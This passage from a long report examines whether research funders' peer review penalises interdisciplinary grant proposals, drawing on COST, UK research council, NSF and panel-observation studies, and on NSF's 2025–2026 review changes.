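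However, these panels had much less power than a panel at the Australian Research Council or the ERC. If the three reviewers agreed, the panel checked and validated their report. If they disagreed, it could pick a mark within the range they had given or, in exceptional cases, ask for one or two more reviews. COST's *Review Panel Members’ Guide* (2024) states that a panel member "does not evaluate any proposal". Seeber and colleagues report that the panels rarely suggested changes to reports and scores.

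"Panel-free" therefore meant that applicants did not have to pick a discipline and that no panel rescored the proposals or had its own share of the awards. By contrast, applicants to most schemes in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, a larger European programme that funds training and mobility, choose one of eight panels, such as chemistry or economics, and the programme funds the highest-scoring proposals within each panel. As in the panel-free programme, reviewers work in threes, and an algorithm suggests them based on their expertise.

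Seeber and colleagues tested several measures, including the one Bromham and colleagues used, and concluded that reviewers disagreed no more about interdisciplinary proposals than about others, although one of the schemes they examined did show a significant effect. The finding also covers the Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, which do have panels. It counts against the idea that interdisciplinary proposals fail because reviewers disagree sharply about them, and so gives less reason to think that the power to settle disputes mattered.

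### The end of the Review Panels

A revision of the rules in COST (2021), in effect since March 2026, abolished the panels of researchers who had handled disputes. COST staff now check the reports and draw up the ranking. Unresolved disagreements go to a small Resolution Committee, chaired by COST's head of science operations and including at least one outside expert. Three outside reviewers still score each proposal, and all proposals still compete in one pool, so the features that Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo credit have not changed.

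It also changed what happens to tied proposals. Under COST's *Proposers' Guidelines* (2024), a Scientific Committee chose among proposals at the cut-off mark based on COST's policy aims, such as geographical and gender balance. COST now ranks tied proposals by their marks for excellence, then by those for impact and implementation, and finally by random draw. Ties should be common, because the total runs only from 0 to 13 and a proposal that meets both thresholds can have only eight different totals. The new rule gives reviewers' opinions of the science more weight in choosing between tied proposals. Whether this helps or hurts interdisciplinary networks will depend on how they score on excellence compared with impact, which cannot be determined from the study of total scores.

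### How panels might create a penalty

Seeber admits that the mechanism is uncertain but suggests that it involves comparison. A proposal that combines physics and chemistry may look like a flawed physics project next to a series of conventional physics projects. COST reviewers had few such comparisons to make because they received proposals one at a time and evaluated fewer than two per call on average, while reviewers of Marie Skłodowska-Curie individual fellowships evaluated about 15.

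The lack of comparisons may also make reviewers' scores less consistent. Seeber and colleagues found that a COST reviewer's score differed from the average for the same proposal by about 7.5 points on a 65-point scale. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, the difference was 7 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, and reviewers who had evaluated more proposals in earlier calls gave scores closer to their fellow reviewers'. COST's system may therefore treat interdisciplinary applicants no worse than others but make every applicant's result depend more on chance. However, the two programmes differ in other ways that could affect how much reviewers disagree, including whether reviewers know the applicants' names.

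COST's earlier selection system could provide a better test because it divided proposals among scientific domains. Bournemouth University's *COST pilot evaluation and selection scheme for interdisciplinary proposals* (2012) announced a separate trial procedure for "trans-domain" proposals, due to start in early 2013. If proposals that crossed domains scored worse than others under the old system and equally well under the new one, the case against disciplinary sorting would be much stronger. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo analysed only calls under the new system, so their data included no COST proposals reviewed by disciplinary panels.

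### Researchers who win grants from several councils

Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, studied investigators rather than proposals. They collected data on 44,419 grants that the UK's seven research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers a group of fields, such as medicine, or engineering and the physical sciences. The authors counted investigators as interdisciplinary if at least two councils had funded them.

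A simple comparison between these investigators and the rest would be misleading, because researchers with several funders are more common at the universities that receive the most money. In 2006–2008 such researchers made up 27% of investigators at the top 40 institutions and 18% elsewhere. Sun and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how likely each lead investigator was to have several funders, based on the university's total funding and on the investigator's grants, papers and citations from 2006 to 2010. They then paired each investigator who had several funders with one who had a single funder and almost the same estimated probability, and compared the grants of the resulting 709 pairs over the next eight years.

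The investigators with several funders won 0.23 more grants each (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.43). Their grants also ranked an average of 3.35 percentile points higher by size among grants from the same council and year (interval about 0.2 to 6.5). Both intervals only just exclude zero, so the advantage could be very small. The pattern was the same when investigators were matched on the years up to 2012 and compared from 2013.

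In a separate comparison of 958 pairs of investigators, matched on their universities and grants from 2006 to 2013, papers from those with several funders received fewer citations, so higher citation counts do not explain their better funding. The gap was 3.4 percentile points for total citations per grant and 3.7 for citations per paper. Sun and colleagues suggest that interdisciplinary researchers may be "late bloomers" who succeed over a longer period. They counted citations for only five years after publication, and some earlier studies had found that interdisciplinary work takes longer to gain recognition.

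The data include only successful proposals, which limits what the study can show about the risks of crossing fields. A biologist who applied to the engineering council and failed would still count as a researcher with one funder. The interdisciplinary group therefore contains only people who had succeeded with a second council at least once. Matching on past grants makes the pairs more alike but doesn't account for failed applications.

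The definition also applies to investigators rather than their projects. An investigator with one purely biological grant and one purely engineering grant counts as interdisciplinary. A chemist who always works with engineers may not count, because a single council funds both fields.

### How both findings can be true

Interdisciplinary researchers can win more grants even if their interdisciplinary proposals fail more often. The table shows three invented researchers over eight years.

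| Researcher | Proposals | Success rate | Expected grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 single-field | 20% | 2.00 |
| Frequent applicant | 15 interdisciplinary | 15% | 2.25 |
| Strong applicant | 6 single-field and 4 interdisciplinary | 25% and 19% | 2.26 |

Interdisciplinary researchers may be rejected more often than specialists but apply often enough to win more funding overall. This is plausible for those who can apply to two councils, since they have more competitions to enter. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the interdisciplinary investigators in their study may have had a lower success rate, but point out that these investigators would then have had to submit far more proposals than their peers. The team thinks it more likely that such researchers become better at attracting funding.

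The strong applicant submits ten proposals, as the specialist does, and wins more because all of them are better. This researcher's interdisciplinary proposals still succeed about a quarter less often than their single-field ones. This shows that interdisciplinary proposals can face a penalty even when the researchers who write them win more without submitting extra applications. So Sun and colleagues could be right about the researchers' ability while Bromham and colleagues are right about the proposals. A researcher deciding whether to add a second field to the next application needs to know the gap between proposals, but the UK study has no evidence on it.

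### Comparing the studies

Like the Australian study, three works cited in Seeber and colleagues' survey of earlier research reported a lower chance of funding for interdisciplinary proposals: a 2006 article by Laudel on how peers review such proposals, a 2008 article by Sandström and Hällsten on nepotism in peer review, and a 2016 report on interdisciplinary reviews by the DFG, Germany's main research funder. Seeber and colleagues give no effect sizes for these works, so their citation supports the direction of the Australian result but not its size.

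The table sets the Australian, COST and UK figures side by side.

| Source | Sample | Measure | Review | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromham and colleagues | 18,476 Australian proposals, 2010–2014 | IDD, from field codes with percentages | Outside assessors, then discipline-based panels | Year; in further models also field, institution, team size and number of codes | Predicted success falls from 20.5% to 14.7% across the IDD scale |
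| Australian Research Council | Proposals to all its schemes, 2017 | Applicants' own label | Varies by scheme | None | 18.5% success, against 18.7% for all proposals |
| Seeber and colleagues | 1,928 COST proposals, 2015–2017 | Several measures | Three matched reviewers, one pool | Several other predictors of scores | No significant effect on scores |
| Sun and colleagues | 709 pairs of UK investigators, 2006–2018 | Grants from two or more councils | Seven councils, each covering a group of fields | Matching on university, earlier grants, papers and citations | 0.23 more grants each; average value 3.35 percentile points higher |

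Only the first study of Australian proposals and the study of COST really conflict, because the Council's 2017 figures use a very broad label and the UK figures include no rejected proposals.

The Australian and European systems differ not only in their use of panels but also in what they fund. COST funds networks, which are meant to bring people together, and its guidelines for applicants give "bridging separate fields" as an example of a suitable objective. COST also asks reviewers whether the network has the necessary range of expertise. A mix of disciplines can therefore earn marks at COST that it might not earn in an ordinary research competition. Reviewers also take less of a risk on a network, since they don't have to decide whether an untried combination of methods will produce results. Seeber leaves open whether a panel-free system would work as well for individual researchers, small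 teams or national funders.

COST's reviewers did not know who the applicants were, which could matter as much as the absence of disciplinary panels. If reviewers can see an applicant's publications, the lower citation counts that Sun and colleagues found could hurt interdisciplinary researchers' chances, however good their proposals are. The lack of a penalty at COST might therefore come from either feature or both.

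The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions could help to separate these explanations. Seeber and colleagues studied disagreement using data on more than 52,000 proposals to three of the programme's schemes. The data include scores, panels and research areas, but the measure of interdisciplinarity is missing for about a fifth of the proposals. Reviewers know the applicants' names, but in two of the schemes, for training networks and staff exchanges, they assess only the proposal's content, not a CV. Those two schemes are the closest match to COST. If interdisciplinary proposals scored lower than others there but not at COST, disciplinary panels would be the most likely explanation. If they scored as well as others in both, the Australian gap would more likely be due to the kind of research the Council funds, its use of track records, or the proposals themselves.

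## How the US National Science Foundation routes proposals and what its records show

At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in almost every field except medicine, a program officer chooses a proposal's reviewers, weighs their advice and recommends whether to fund it. This gives one employee's judgement more weight than in Australia, where panels recommend which proposals to fund, or at COST, where reviewers' scores largely determine which networks win.

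NSF does not ask applicants whether their proposals are interdisciplinary, so its records cannot show whether such proposals are less successful under this system. They do include figures on proposals that went to more than one panel, awards that more than one division paid for, and the size of teams. The figures give conflicting impressions, and none measures a penalty directly. They predate December 2025, when NSF relaxed its review rules and started replacing the divisions that had run its programs.

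### From submission to decision

NSF consists of directorates for broad areas such as biology, engineering and computing. Before the reorganisation, the directorates contained divisions for narrower areas, such as physics and chemistry, and the divisions ran the programs that awarded grants. NSF describes the procedure in *National Science Foundation's Merit Review Process, Fiscal Year 2016* (2017). An applicant submits a proposal to a funding opportunity, and NSF assigns it to one or more programs. In fiscal year (FY) 2016, which ended in September 2016, NSF returned 2.8% of proposals without review, for example because they did not fit the opportunity.

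The program officer then chooses among three methods of outside review. Most often, panellists read the proposals and meet to discuss them. Ad hoc reviewers can instead send written reviews without meeting. Many programs combine the two methods. The panel may receive the ad hoc reviews before it meets, or the program officer may request them afterwards if the panel lacked some expertise. A later request could help an interdisciplinary applicant. If a panel of computer scientists says it cannot judge a proposal's economics, the program officer can still ask an economist before making a recommendation.

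The reviewers only advise. In FY 2021 NSF turned down nearly 1,500 proposals rated at least as high as the average funded proposal, which scored 4.1 out of 5 (Rissi 2023, *Merit Review Process*). NSF had too little money to fund every good proposal, but it also did not choose strictly in order of rating.

Program officers also think about their awards as a group. They consider whether a risky project might transform a field, whether a promising new area needs more researchers, and whether someone else could pay. A program officer can therefore justify funding an interdisciplinary proposal that reviewers rated slightly below a conventional one. Program officers can also easily pass over such a proposal by saying it belongs in another program. A more senior official, traditionally the division director, checks every recommendation.

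Other programs can help review a proposal, fund it, or both. Suppose a computing program receives a proposal about how people bargain with software agents. The program officer could ask a colleague in economics to have an economics panel review it too, which is called multi-panel review. The colleague could also agree to pay part of the cost, which is called co-funding. Either arrangement depends on both program officers thinking the project is worth the extra work.

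### What applicants can influence

Applicants have the most influence before they submit. Their choice of funding opportunity largely determines which program handles the proposal. They can also suggest reviewers, although program officers are free to look elsewhere. Program officers find reviewers through their own knowledge, conference talks, publication databases, other reviewers' recommendations and the proposal's reference list. An interdisciplinary applicant therefore has reason to cite researchers who could judge the whole project as well as the leading specialists in each field, because a program officer who sees only specialists in the references may well invite no one else.

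NSF has no equivalent of the field codes and the question about interdisciplinarity on the Australian application form. The program officer has to recognize from the proposal itself that a project needs an unusual mix of reviewers, so the applicant has to make this clear.

After a rejection, applicants receive the reviews without the reviewers' names, plus a summary of any panel discussion. They can ask the program officer for an explanation and then request a formal reconsideration, but this almost never succeeds. In FY 2016, NSF declined more than 37,000 proposals, received 25 requests for reconsideration and upheld its decision in all of them. Submitting another proposal is a more realistic route to funding. Researchers submitted an average of 2.4 research proposals for each award between FY 2014 and FY 2016, and NSF inferred from the pattern across directorates that some applied to several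 directorates before winning an award.

### Panels and ad hoc reviewers in different fields

In FY 2021, panels alone reviewed about 69% of NSF's 43,606 proposals, panels and ad hoc reviewers together reviewed another 23%, and ad hoc reviewers alone reviewed 6%. NSF staff reviewed the remaining 3% or so internally, which its rules allow for some types of proposal, including certain exploratory and interdisciplinary ones. The panel-only share was 63% in FY 2012, according to NSF's *National Science Foundation's Merit Review Process, Fiscal Year 2012* (2013), and 67% in FY 2016. Panels are attractive partly because they are faster. In FY 2016, NSF decided 80% of panel-only proposals within six months, compared with 61% of those that went only to ad hoc reviewers.

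The average conceals large differences between directorates, as these FY 2021 figures from Rissi show.

| Directorate | Panel only | Panel and ad hoc | Ad hoc only | Outside reviews per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 91% | 6% | 1% | 4.2 |
| Education | 87% | 6% | 2% | 4.1 |
| Engineering | 84% | 6% | 7% | 3.8 |
| Mathematical and physical sciences | 74% | 17% | 7% | 3.5 |
| Biology | 44% | 51% | 2% | 4.6 |
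| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 25% | 68% | 4% | 4.5 |
| Geosciences | 17% | 62% | 16% | 4.4 |
| All of NSF | 69% | 23% | 6% | 4.0 |

A program officer can match an ad hoc reviewer closely to one proposal, whereas a panellist has to cover a whole batch. A researcher choosing a directorate for a project in computing and economics was therefore also choosing a kind of review. The computing directorate would almost certainly have used only panellists, while the social sciences directorate would probably have used at least one reviewer with closely matched expertise. This does not prove that the social sciences directorate treated such projects better, especially since Schölvinck and colleagues doubt that ad hoc reviews have much effect on panels.

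Panels also make it easy to compare proposals, which NSF considers an advantage. Seeber suspects that this comparison hurts interdisciplinary proposals because they look odd beside a series of conventional ones. If he is right, the problem could easily have arisen in the computing directorate in FY 2021.

### Fewer reviews and fewer discussions

NSF changed its rules when it was short of time and staff. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 had led it to cancel review panels and left a backlog of proposals. By February 2026, its staffing was 65% of what it had been a year earlier, according to Cobb's *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (2026). A staff memo of 1 December 2025, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), presented the changes as a way to process the backlog and commit the year's budget before the end of September 2026.

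Since 8 December 2025, NSF program officers have needed only two reviews of a proposal that requires outside review. Previously, they needed at least three, or a written justification for having fewer. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), a supplement to its guide for applicants, introduced the change.

The supplement is inconsistent about how many of the two reviews NSF staff can write. Its summary of the change allows one to be internal. The sentence it inserts into the guide requires two reviewers, "which can be conducted internally by NSF staff". Read literally, that would let staff write both.

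Under the memo, a program officer may substitute one internal review in "rare circumstances", when requests to outside experts have failed to produce two reviews. The normal minimum is therefore two outside reviews, with one outside and one internal allowed as an exception. *NSF BIO Directorate Leaders Clarify Organizational and Process Changes* (Seger, 2026) reports that the biology directorate described its own rule as at least two outside reviews.

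An internal reviewer must know the subject well enough and have no conflict of interest, but can be the program officer who recommends the decision. For an interdisciplinary proposal, someone who knows one of its fields well could therefore supply half of the reviews and also recommend the decision.

The memo also reduced the role of panel discussions. *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from COSSA, an association of US social science organisations, describes panels as now optional. Some proposals already bypassed panels, with 6% going only to ad hoc reviewers in FY 2021. Now a proposal that goes to a panel can also receive an award without discussion if the program officer finds the individual reviews convincing enough.

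Program officers could already decline low-scoring proposals without discussion, and NSF now strongly encourages them to do so. Panellists used to be able to request discussion of a proposal that the program officer had set aside, but NSF decided to remove this option. It could have helped an interdisciplinary applicant whose proposal only one panellist understood. That panellist can still write a favourable review but can no longer request a discussion to explain the proposal to the others.

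A single misunderstanding also has more effect when there are fewer reviews. Suppose four reviewers would rate a proposal 5, 5, 5 and 2, and the 2 comes from someone who does not understand one of the proposal's fields. The average is 4.25, slightly above the FY 2021 average for funded proposals. If the program officer recruits only two of the four at random, the average is equally likely to be 5 or 3.5. The expected score is still 4.25, but the actual score depends much more on who agrees to write a review.

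The outcome for a proposal with a 5 and a 2 then depends on the program officer. The biology directorate uses panel discussions for proposals with variable scores, so a panel there would discuss this one. Elsewhere, a program officer who looked mainly at the average might decline it. Seeber and colleagues found that European reviewers disagreed no more about interdisciplinary proposals than about others, so this extra element of chance may affect all applicants about equally.

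Applicants will also learn less from a rejection, because most panel summaries are now supposed to be no longer than five sentences. The summaries should still mention significant differences of opinion, and the individual reviews contain more detail. But reviewers write those before the panel meets, so if the panel decides in discussion that the two halves of a project do not fit together, the applicant may get only a sentence about it.

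The memo allows case-by-case exceptions for large or complex investments and gives "Interdisciplinary competitions" as an example. These exceptions could preserve fuller review for special competitions, but the memo does not guarantee it for interdisciplinary proposals submitted to ordinary programs.

### Sections in place of divisions

NSF announced a reorganisation on 15 December 2025. Directorate leaders now report to a Chief Science Officer, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026). The directorates took different approaches to reorganising below that level.

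The biology directorate, which had lost 40% of its staff, eliminated its four divisions and grouped its work under three themes: the basic processes of life, living systems, and tools and infrastructure. Its leaders hope this will stop program staff from working in isolation, and they plan to look for ways to promote work across disciplines.

The computing directorate also moved to thematic sections, according to a letter NSF sent to computing researchers in early 2026. One section covers the foundations of both computing and AI. Three others deal with software, with intelligent and physical systems, and with education and the human side of computing. A fifth covers large centres and testbeds, and a separate office handles computing infrastructure for research.

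The mathematical and physical sciences changed less. Luo and Berkowitz, in *A message from NSF MPS leadership on reorganization and merit review changes*, wrote that the five former divisions (astronomy, chemistry, materials research, mathematics and physics) had become sections "grouped according to those scientific areas".

NSF has also made its funding opportunities fewer and broader. In August 2026 it released 12 new ones, together worth over $1.5 billion, for basic research across the sciences and engineering. With a broad opportunity, applicants don't have to guess which narrow program would accept an unusual project. It may also bring together more varied proposals, which would make an interdisciplinary one look less strange.

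### The position in late 2026

The December 2025 rules apparently still apply, since in August 2026 NSF listed its current guide as the 2024 edition plus two supplements, the December notice and another from January 2026. In May the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants that would, among other things, give political appointees the power to approve awards. NSF planned to align its own process with them, which would have been a much larger change. In November, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reported that NSF had dropped this plan for the time being.

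NSF assigns each proposal to a program, and the program officer then selects the panellists. An NSF applicant could in principle face a panel that the program officer had assembled with that proposal in mind, whereas an ERC applicant competes within one of 27 panels, each with its own ranking. In practice, most NSF reviewing could fairly be described as assignment to disciplinary panels, because panels took part in the review of 92% of proposals in FY 2021 and most programs belonged to a disciplinary division.

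The term "discipline-based review panels" describes NSF less accurately now than it once did. NSF may fund or decline a proposal without a panel discussion, and in biology and computing, thematic units handle the proposals. A project that combines two areas of computing may therefore no longer cross an organisational boundary. But the new computing sections are all within computing, so a project that combines computing and economics still crosses from one directorate to another.

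Those larger boundaries will probably remain. Stone (2026), who is performing the duties of NSF's director, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that opportunities for discovery research will advance understanding "within a given directorate's disciplines". He also acknowledged that other forms of review may better suit projects that span disciplines, and promised experiments with these forms of review.

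In *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, also recommends inviting expert reviews from a wider range of disciplines. This will be hard to combine with a minimum of two reviews, because two specialists cannot cover a proposal in three fields unless one of them knows two. NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, told the Board in February 2026 that it was difficult to recruit reviewers for small research communities and rapidly developing technologies. Many new combinations of fields are both small and developing rapidly.

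In many cases, the program officer now matters more than the panel. An officer interested in a project that crosses fields has more freedom to find suitable reviewers, give less weight to an uninformed objection and recommend an award, but an uninterested officer also has more freedom to set the project aside. In this respect NSF has moved away from both the Australian system and COST's, so results from those systems don't predict very well how interdisciplinary proposals will fare at NSF.

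### Proposals that went to more than one panel

Multi-panel review was rare from FY 2006 to FY 2016. In FY 2006 it covered 2.7% of the research proposals that panels considered. The share fell almost every year until FY 2015, when it was 1.2%, and rose to 1.6% in FY 2016. NSF noted that most multidisciplinary proposals do not go to several panels, so these figures cover only a small part of such proposals.

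For years, proposals reviewed by more than one panel had success rates consistently 4 to 6 percentage points higher than proposals reviewed by a single panel. That pattern ended in FY 2015, and in FY 2016 the success rate for proposals reviewed by more than one panel was 2 points lower.

The fall in FY 2016 could easily be due to chance. NSF acted on about 41,000 research proposals that year. If roughly nine in ten went to a panel, about 600 went to more than one. With a success rate near 22%, the standard error for a group of that size is about 1.7 percentage points, so a 2-point gap is unremarkable. The earlier advantage is less likely to be due to chance because it was larger and recurred year after year.

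That advantage does not show that NSF favoured interdisciplinary proposals, because program officers chose which ones got a second panel. Organising one takes work, so officers may have done it mainly for proposals they already liked. The invented figures below show how this could make a penalty look like an advantage.

| Invented group | Proposals | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-field, one panel | 5,000 | 1,100 | 22% |
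| Interdisciplinary, one panel | 900 | 153 | 17% |
| Interdisciplinary, two panels | 100 | 27 | 27% |

In this example, 180 of 1,000 interdisciplinary proposals are funded, or 18%, which is 4 percentage points below the rate for single-field proposals. But an analyst who knows only how many panels reviewed each proposal would compare 27% for two panels with about 21% for one, so multi-panel proposals would seem to be almost 6 points ahead. The less successful interdisciplinary proposals, which went to one panel, would be counted in the much larger single-panel group.

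The selection could also work in the other direction if program officers asked for another panel when the first was confused or divided, since the proposals with two panels would then be unusually doubtful cases. The published figures do not show which practice was more common, or whether this changed around FY 2015. A second panel may also bring in a second program that can share the cost, which would raise a proposal's chances even if neither panel was especially enthusiastic. To measure the effect of a second panel, NSF would have to choose at random which of several similar proposals received one.

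### Awards with more than one funder

Co-funding was much more common. In FY 2016, 1,051 research awards, or about 12% of the total, received money from more than one division. On average, 2.3 divisions contributed to each. In 383 cases all the divisions belonged to one directorate, and the other 668 awards received money from more than one directorate.

Very few of these projects can have gone to several panels. If about 600 proposals went to more than one panel and about a fifth were funded, that makes about 120 awards. Even if all of those were co-funded, more than 900 others were co-funded without a second panel. Program officers were evidently willing to help fund a project from another division without sending it to their own panel, so an interdisciplinary proposal does not have to satisfy two panels to get money from two places.

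This figure doesn't measure the success rate, however, because a proposal counts as co-funded only after it wins, and nobody knows how many rejected proposals were candidates for co-funding. If the 1,051 awards came from 4,000 candidates, the success rate was 26%, higher than the overall rate of roughly 21% for research proposals. If they came from 7,000, it was 15%, about as far below the overall rate as the most interdisciplinary Australian proposals were below single-field ones.

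Co-funding is also an imperfect sign that an award is interdisciplinary. NSF excluded contributions from its international office and from its program for states that receive little research money, since neither implies a mix of fields. But it could not exclude cases in which a division contributed mainly because a colleague's budget was short. It also missed interdisciplinary projects that one division funded alone and those that combined two programs in the same division.

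### Team size

In FY 2016, 19% of proposals with several investigators succeeded, compared with 23% of those with one. The gap was 3 to 5 percentage points in every year from FY 2006 to FY 2016, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reading this as evidence of a penalty assumes that proposals with several investigators span several fields, but in the Australian data, team size was almost unrelated to how widely a proposal's field codes were spread.

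Cost is another possible explanation for the gap. In FY 2016, NSF funded 3,549 projects with one investigator, for a total of $1.33 billion, and 3,524 projects with several, for $2.46 billion. The averages were about $375,000 and $697,000 per project. A program officer with a limited budget has to give up nearly two small projects to fund one large one, so large projects may need stronger reviews to win.

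In the Australian study, proposals with more chief investigators did slightly better, whereas team proposals did worse at NSF. The two results could both be right if teams asked for much larger grants than single investigators at NSF but not in Australia, or if the mix of fields differed. Comparing single-investigator and team proposals with similar budgets in the same NSF program would be more informative than the national totals.

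### After FY 2016

Rissi's digest for FY 2021 gives funding rates by directorate, which ranged from 20% in engineering and education to 45% in geosciences. These differences are much larger than those in the older records, so any new comparison of success rates would have to account for directorate. The digest has no tables on multi-panel review, co-funding or the success rates of teams.

The reorganisation makes the older series hard to continue. The FY 2016 count of co-funded awards relied on divisions, and biology no longer has any. A project that once drew on two biology divisions may now belong to one theme, so the number of co-funded awards could drop even if NSF funded just as much interdisciplinary work. Multi-panel review could also become rarer just because program officers hold fewer panel discussions.

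NSF now has an Office of Metascience, which will study how well the agency's new initiatives work, according to a September 2026 NSF announcement. The office's researchers could avoid these problems by classifying proposals, including rejected ones, by their text rather than by which parts of NSF reviewed or funded them.

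## What observers saw inside review panels

A few researchers have tried to learn how reviewers arrive at their scores by sitting in on panel meetings or interviewing panellists soon afterwards. They found that reviewers tend to judge the part of an interdisciplinary proposal that they know and hold back from judging the rest. Panel discussion sometimes corrected this and sometimes made it worse.

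Observing panels can show how a disadvantage for interdisciplinary proposals might arise, but not how large it is. An observer may hear why a panel marked a proposal down, but can't know how the same panel would have scored an equally good single-field proposal, or how often other panels mark proposals down for the same reason.

### Observations in Norway and the EU

Most of the recent evidence comes from one researcher's fieldwork. In *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) observed panels and interviewed their members to explore why interdisciplinary proposals might be less successful. She found that individual assessments were partial and tended towards cognitive particularism, the preference for work that resembles one's own. The funder's rules and the panel's discussion could preserve or even strengthen these tendencies. Oxley calls the analysis exploratory.

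Cognitive particularism is a reviewer's belief that the best research is the kind they do themselves. The usual safeguards against favouring friends don't prevent it, because a reviewer can declare every conflict of interest and still hold this belief. It could hurt interdisciplinary proposals even when no reviewer is hostile to them, because each reviewer recognises only part of the project as their own kind of work.

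Oxley's conference paper on why panels avoid risk, *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (2025), reports fieldwork covering 75 panels and 82 interviews, from eight competitions at five funders over three years. A later presentation by Oxley, Schjølberg and Strøm, *Hvordan jobber fageksperter med vurdering av søknader* (2026), reports 81 panels in nine competitions and 94 interviews. The smaller figures probably describe an earlier stage of the same fieldwork. The presentation gives one total for three of Oxley's papers, including the one on interdisciplinary proposals, so that paper may draw on fewer than 81 panels.

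The funders were the Research Council of Norway, the Norwegian foundation Stiftelsen Dam, the Nordic funder NordForsk, the EU's executive agencies and European research partnerships. By 2023 Oxley had worked at the Research Council of Norway for 14 years, and at NordForsk before that (University of Oslo, 2023). This probably helped her get into so many closed meetings. But she was also studying her own employer, and some panellists may have been more careful than usual because a colleague of the funder's staff was listening.

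### Interviews with American fellowship panels

Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006), in *Beyond blind faith*, studied how panellists from many disciplines reach decisions that they themselves regard as fair. They conducted 81 interviews about 12 panels in five American fellowship competitions, all in the humanities and social sciences. Sixty-six interviews were with 49 panellists, 17 of whom were interviewed again the next year, and 15 were with program officers and panel chairs. Historians were the largest group of panellists, with 14 of the 49, while philosophy and economics had two each.

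Every panellist believed that the panel had found the most deserving proposals. This is evidence about how panels keep their members' trust, but it doesn't show whether the decisions were right, because nobody followed the rejected applicants.

No member of these panels could judge everything, so the panels developed customs for working together. Panellists deferred to whoever knew the topic and gave each discipline the most say over its own proposals. They also tried to judge each proposal by the standards of the applicant's field. A political scientist, for instance, might want a clear hypothesis from another political scientist but not from an anthropologist. Conflict arose most often when panellists broke these customs.

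The competitions were more favourable to interdisciplinary work than most. Funders chose panellists partly for their appreciation of it, and almost all the proposals borrowed theories, materials or methods from other fields. But every panellist had trained in a discipline, and every proposal was still based in one. Judging by the standards of the applicant's own discipline works well for such proposals. When a historian borrows from anthropology, for example, the panel can treat the project as history. But if a project belongs equally to history and economics, the rule leaves it unclear which discipline's standards apply.

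Lamont and colleagues had hoped to compare these panels with disciplinary ones at the National Science Foundation. Its social science division agreed, but the agency's general counsel's office refused access under the Privacy Act. Their interviews therefore can't show whether mixed panels treat interdisciplinary proposals better than disciplinary panels do.

### Reviewers who know half of a proposal

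Interdisciplinary proposals can run into trouble before the panel meets. Peer review depends on applicants having peers, people who work on similar topics in the same field. Laudel points out in *Conclave in the Tower of Babel* that applicants who combine expertise in a new way have no such peers.

A NordForsk reviewer described such a case to Oxley. Half of the project was in a field the reviewer did not know, so the reviewer hesitated to give it the highest mark and chose one in between. That seems reasonable, even conscientious, but if every reviewer does it, a project that is excellent in both halves gets only decent marks, even though no reviewer has a low opinion of it.

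A decent score can also delay an applicant's next proposal. The Research Council of Norway's FRIPRO scheme scores proposals out of 7, and applicants who score below 5.5 must wait longer than usual to reapply, according to Times Higher Education's *Research grant assessments under scrutiny amid disparities* (2025).

The same article describes a proposal to study the long-term health effects of past pandemics using both laboratory work and social science. Svenn-Erik Mamelund wrote the proposal and sent nearly the same text to FRIPRO and the ERC. FRIPRO gave it 4 out of 7, while the ERC gave it an A but had no money left to fund it. Mamelund received individual comments from seven ERC reviewers and a joint statement from three FRIPRO panellists.

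This is one applicant's account, and the press doesn't report on applicants who get the same score twice, so it doesn't show that FRIPRO lacked the right expertise. The ERC also sorts proposals into disciplinary panels, so the sorting alone can't explain the difference in scores. With more reviewers, the ERC may have had someone who understood each half of the proposal, or Mamelund may have been assigned more lenient reviewers.

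Reviewers can't always tell why interdisciplinary projects fail. One FRIPRO panellist thought that none of the scheme's large interdisciplinary projects had won funding, and did not know whether to blame the panel or the proposals. The panellist admitted to not finding the projects interesting, which could be due to cognitive particularism or to the projects being dull.

### Conflicting standards of evidence

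Even a reviewer who understands both halves of an interdisciplinary proposal may apply a standard that only one half can meet. A geographer told Lamont and colleagues about a dispute over a proposal on how people talk about illness and use it to mobilise protest. A political scientist on the panel wanted to know how many people were actually sick. The geographer thought the question missed the point, because the project was about what people said.

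Both reviewers were applying a standard that makes sense in some field. A proposal that crosses fields is more likely to be judged by two such standards at once, and satisfying both takes space. An applicant with 15 pages can use them all for one method, or about seven for each of two. With two methods, the specialists in each field see about half the detail they are used to.

In one NordForsk panel, outside reviewers had been extremely critical of the scientific quality of a radically interdisciplinary project. Two panellists thought the reviewers had misread it. They believed that explaining how the fields fitted together had left less room for disciplinary detail, and that the project should not have to advance each field as far as a specialised project would.

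A funder may not be able to repair a panel's lack of expertise by adding closely matched ad hoc reviewers, because a specialist may be the person who notices most clearly what the proposal leaves out. The critics could also have been right, since a project that depends on bad chemistry won't produce a breakthrough, however well the chemistry fits with the sociology.

An art historian in the American study said that students whose work draws on anthropology risk being seen as "closet anthropologists" by traditional art historians, and that anthropologists don't take them seriously either. Panellists admired intellectual breadth, but several worried about projects that borrowed another field's vocabulary without learning its methods. They described these projects with words such as "lazy" and "flashy", which some interdisciplinary proposals presumably deserve.

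### Deference to the specialist in the room

When panellists can't judge a proposal, they rely on a colleague who can. An anthropologist told Lamont and colleagues about always deferring to others on philosophy. A historian wanted to challenge a colleague's view of some proposals on Russia, but gave way when the colleague said that eleven books in Russian already covered the subject. Another panellist, the only historian in the room, felt almost uncomfortable about how readily everyone else deferred.

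This spares panels much uninformed argument, but it also gives one person something close to a veto. The specialists were often severe because they could see weaknesses that outsiders missed. One chair said that the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals got through.

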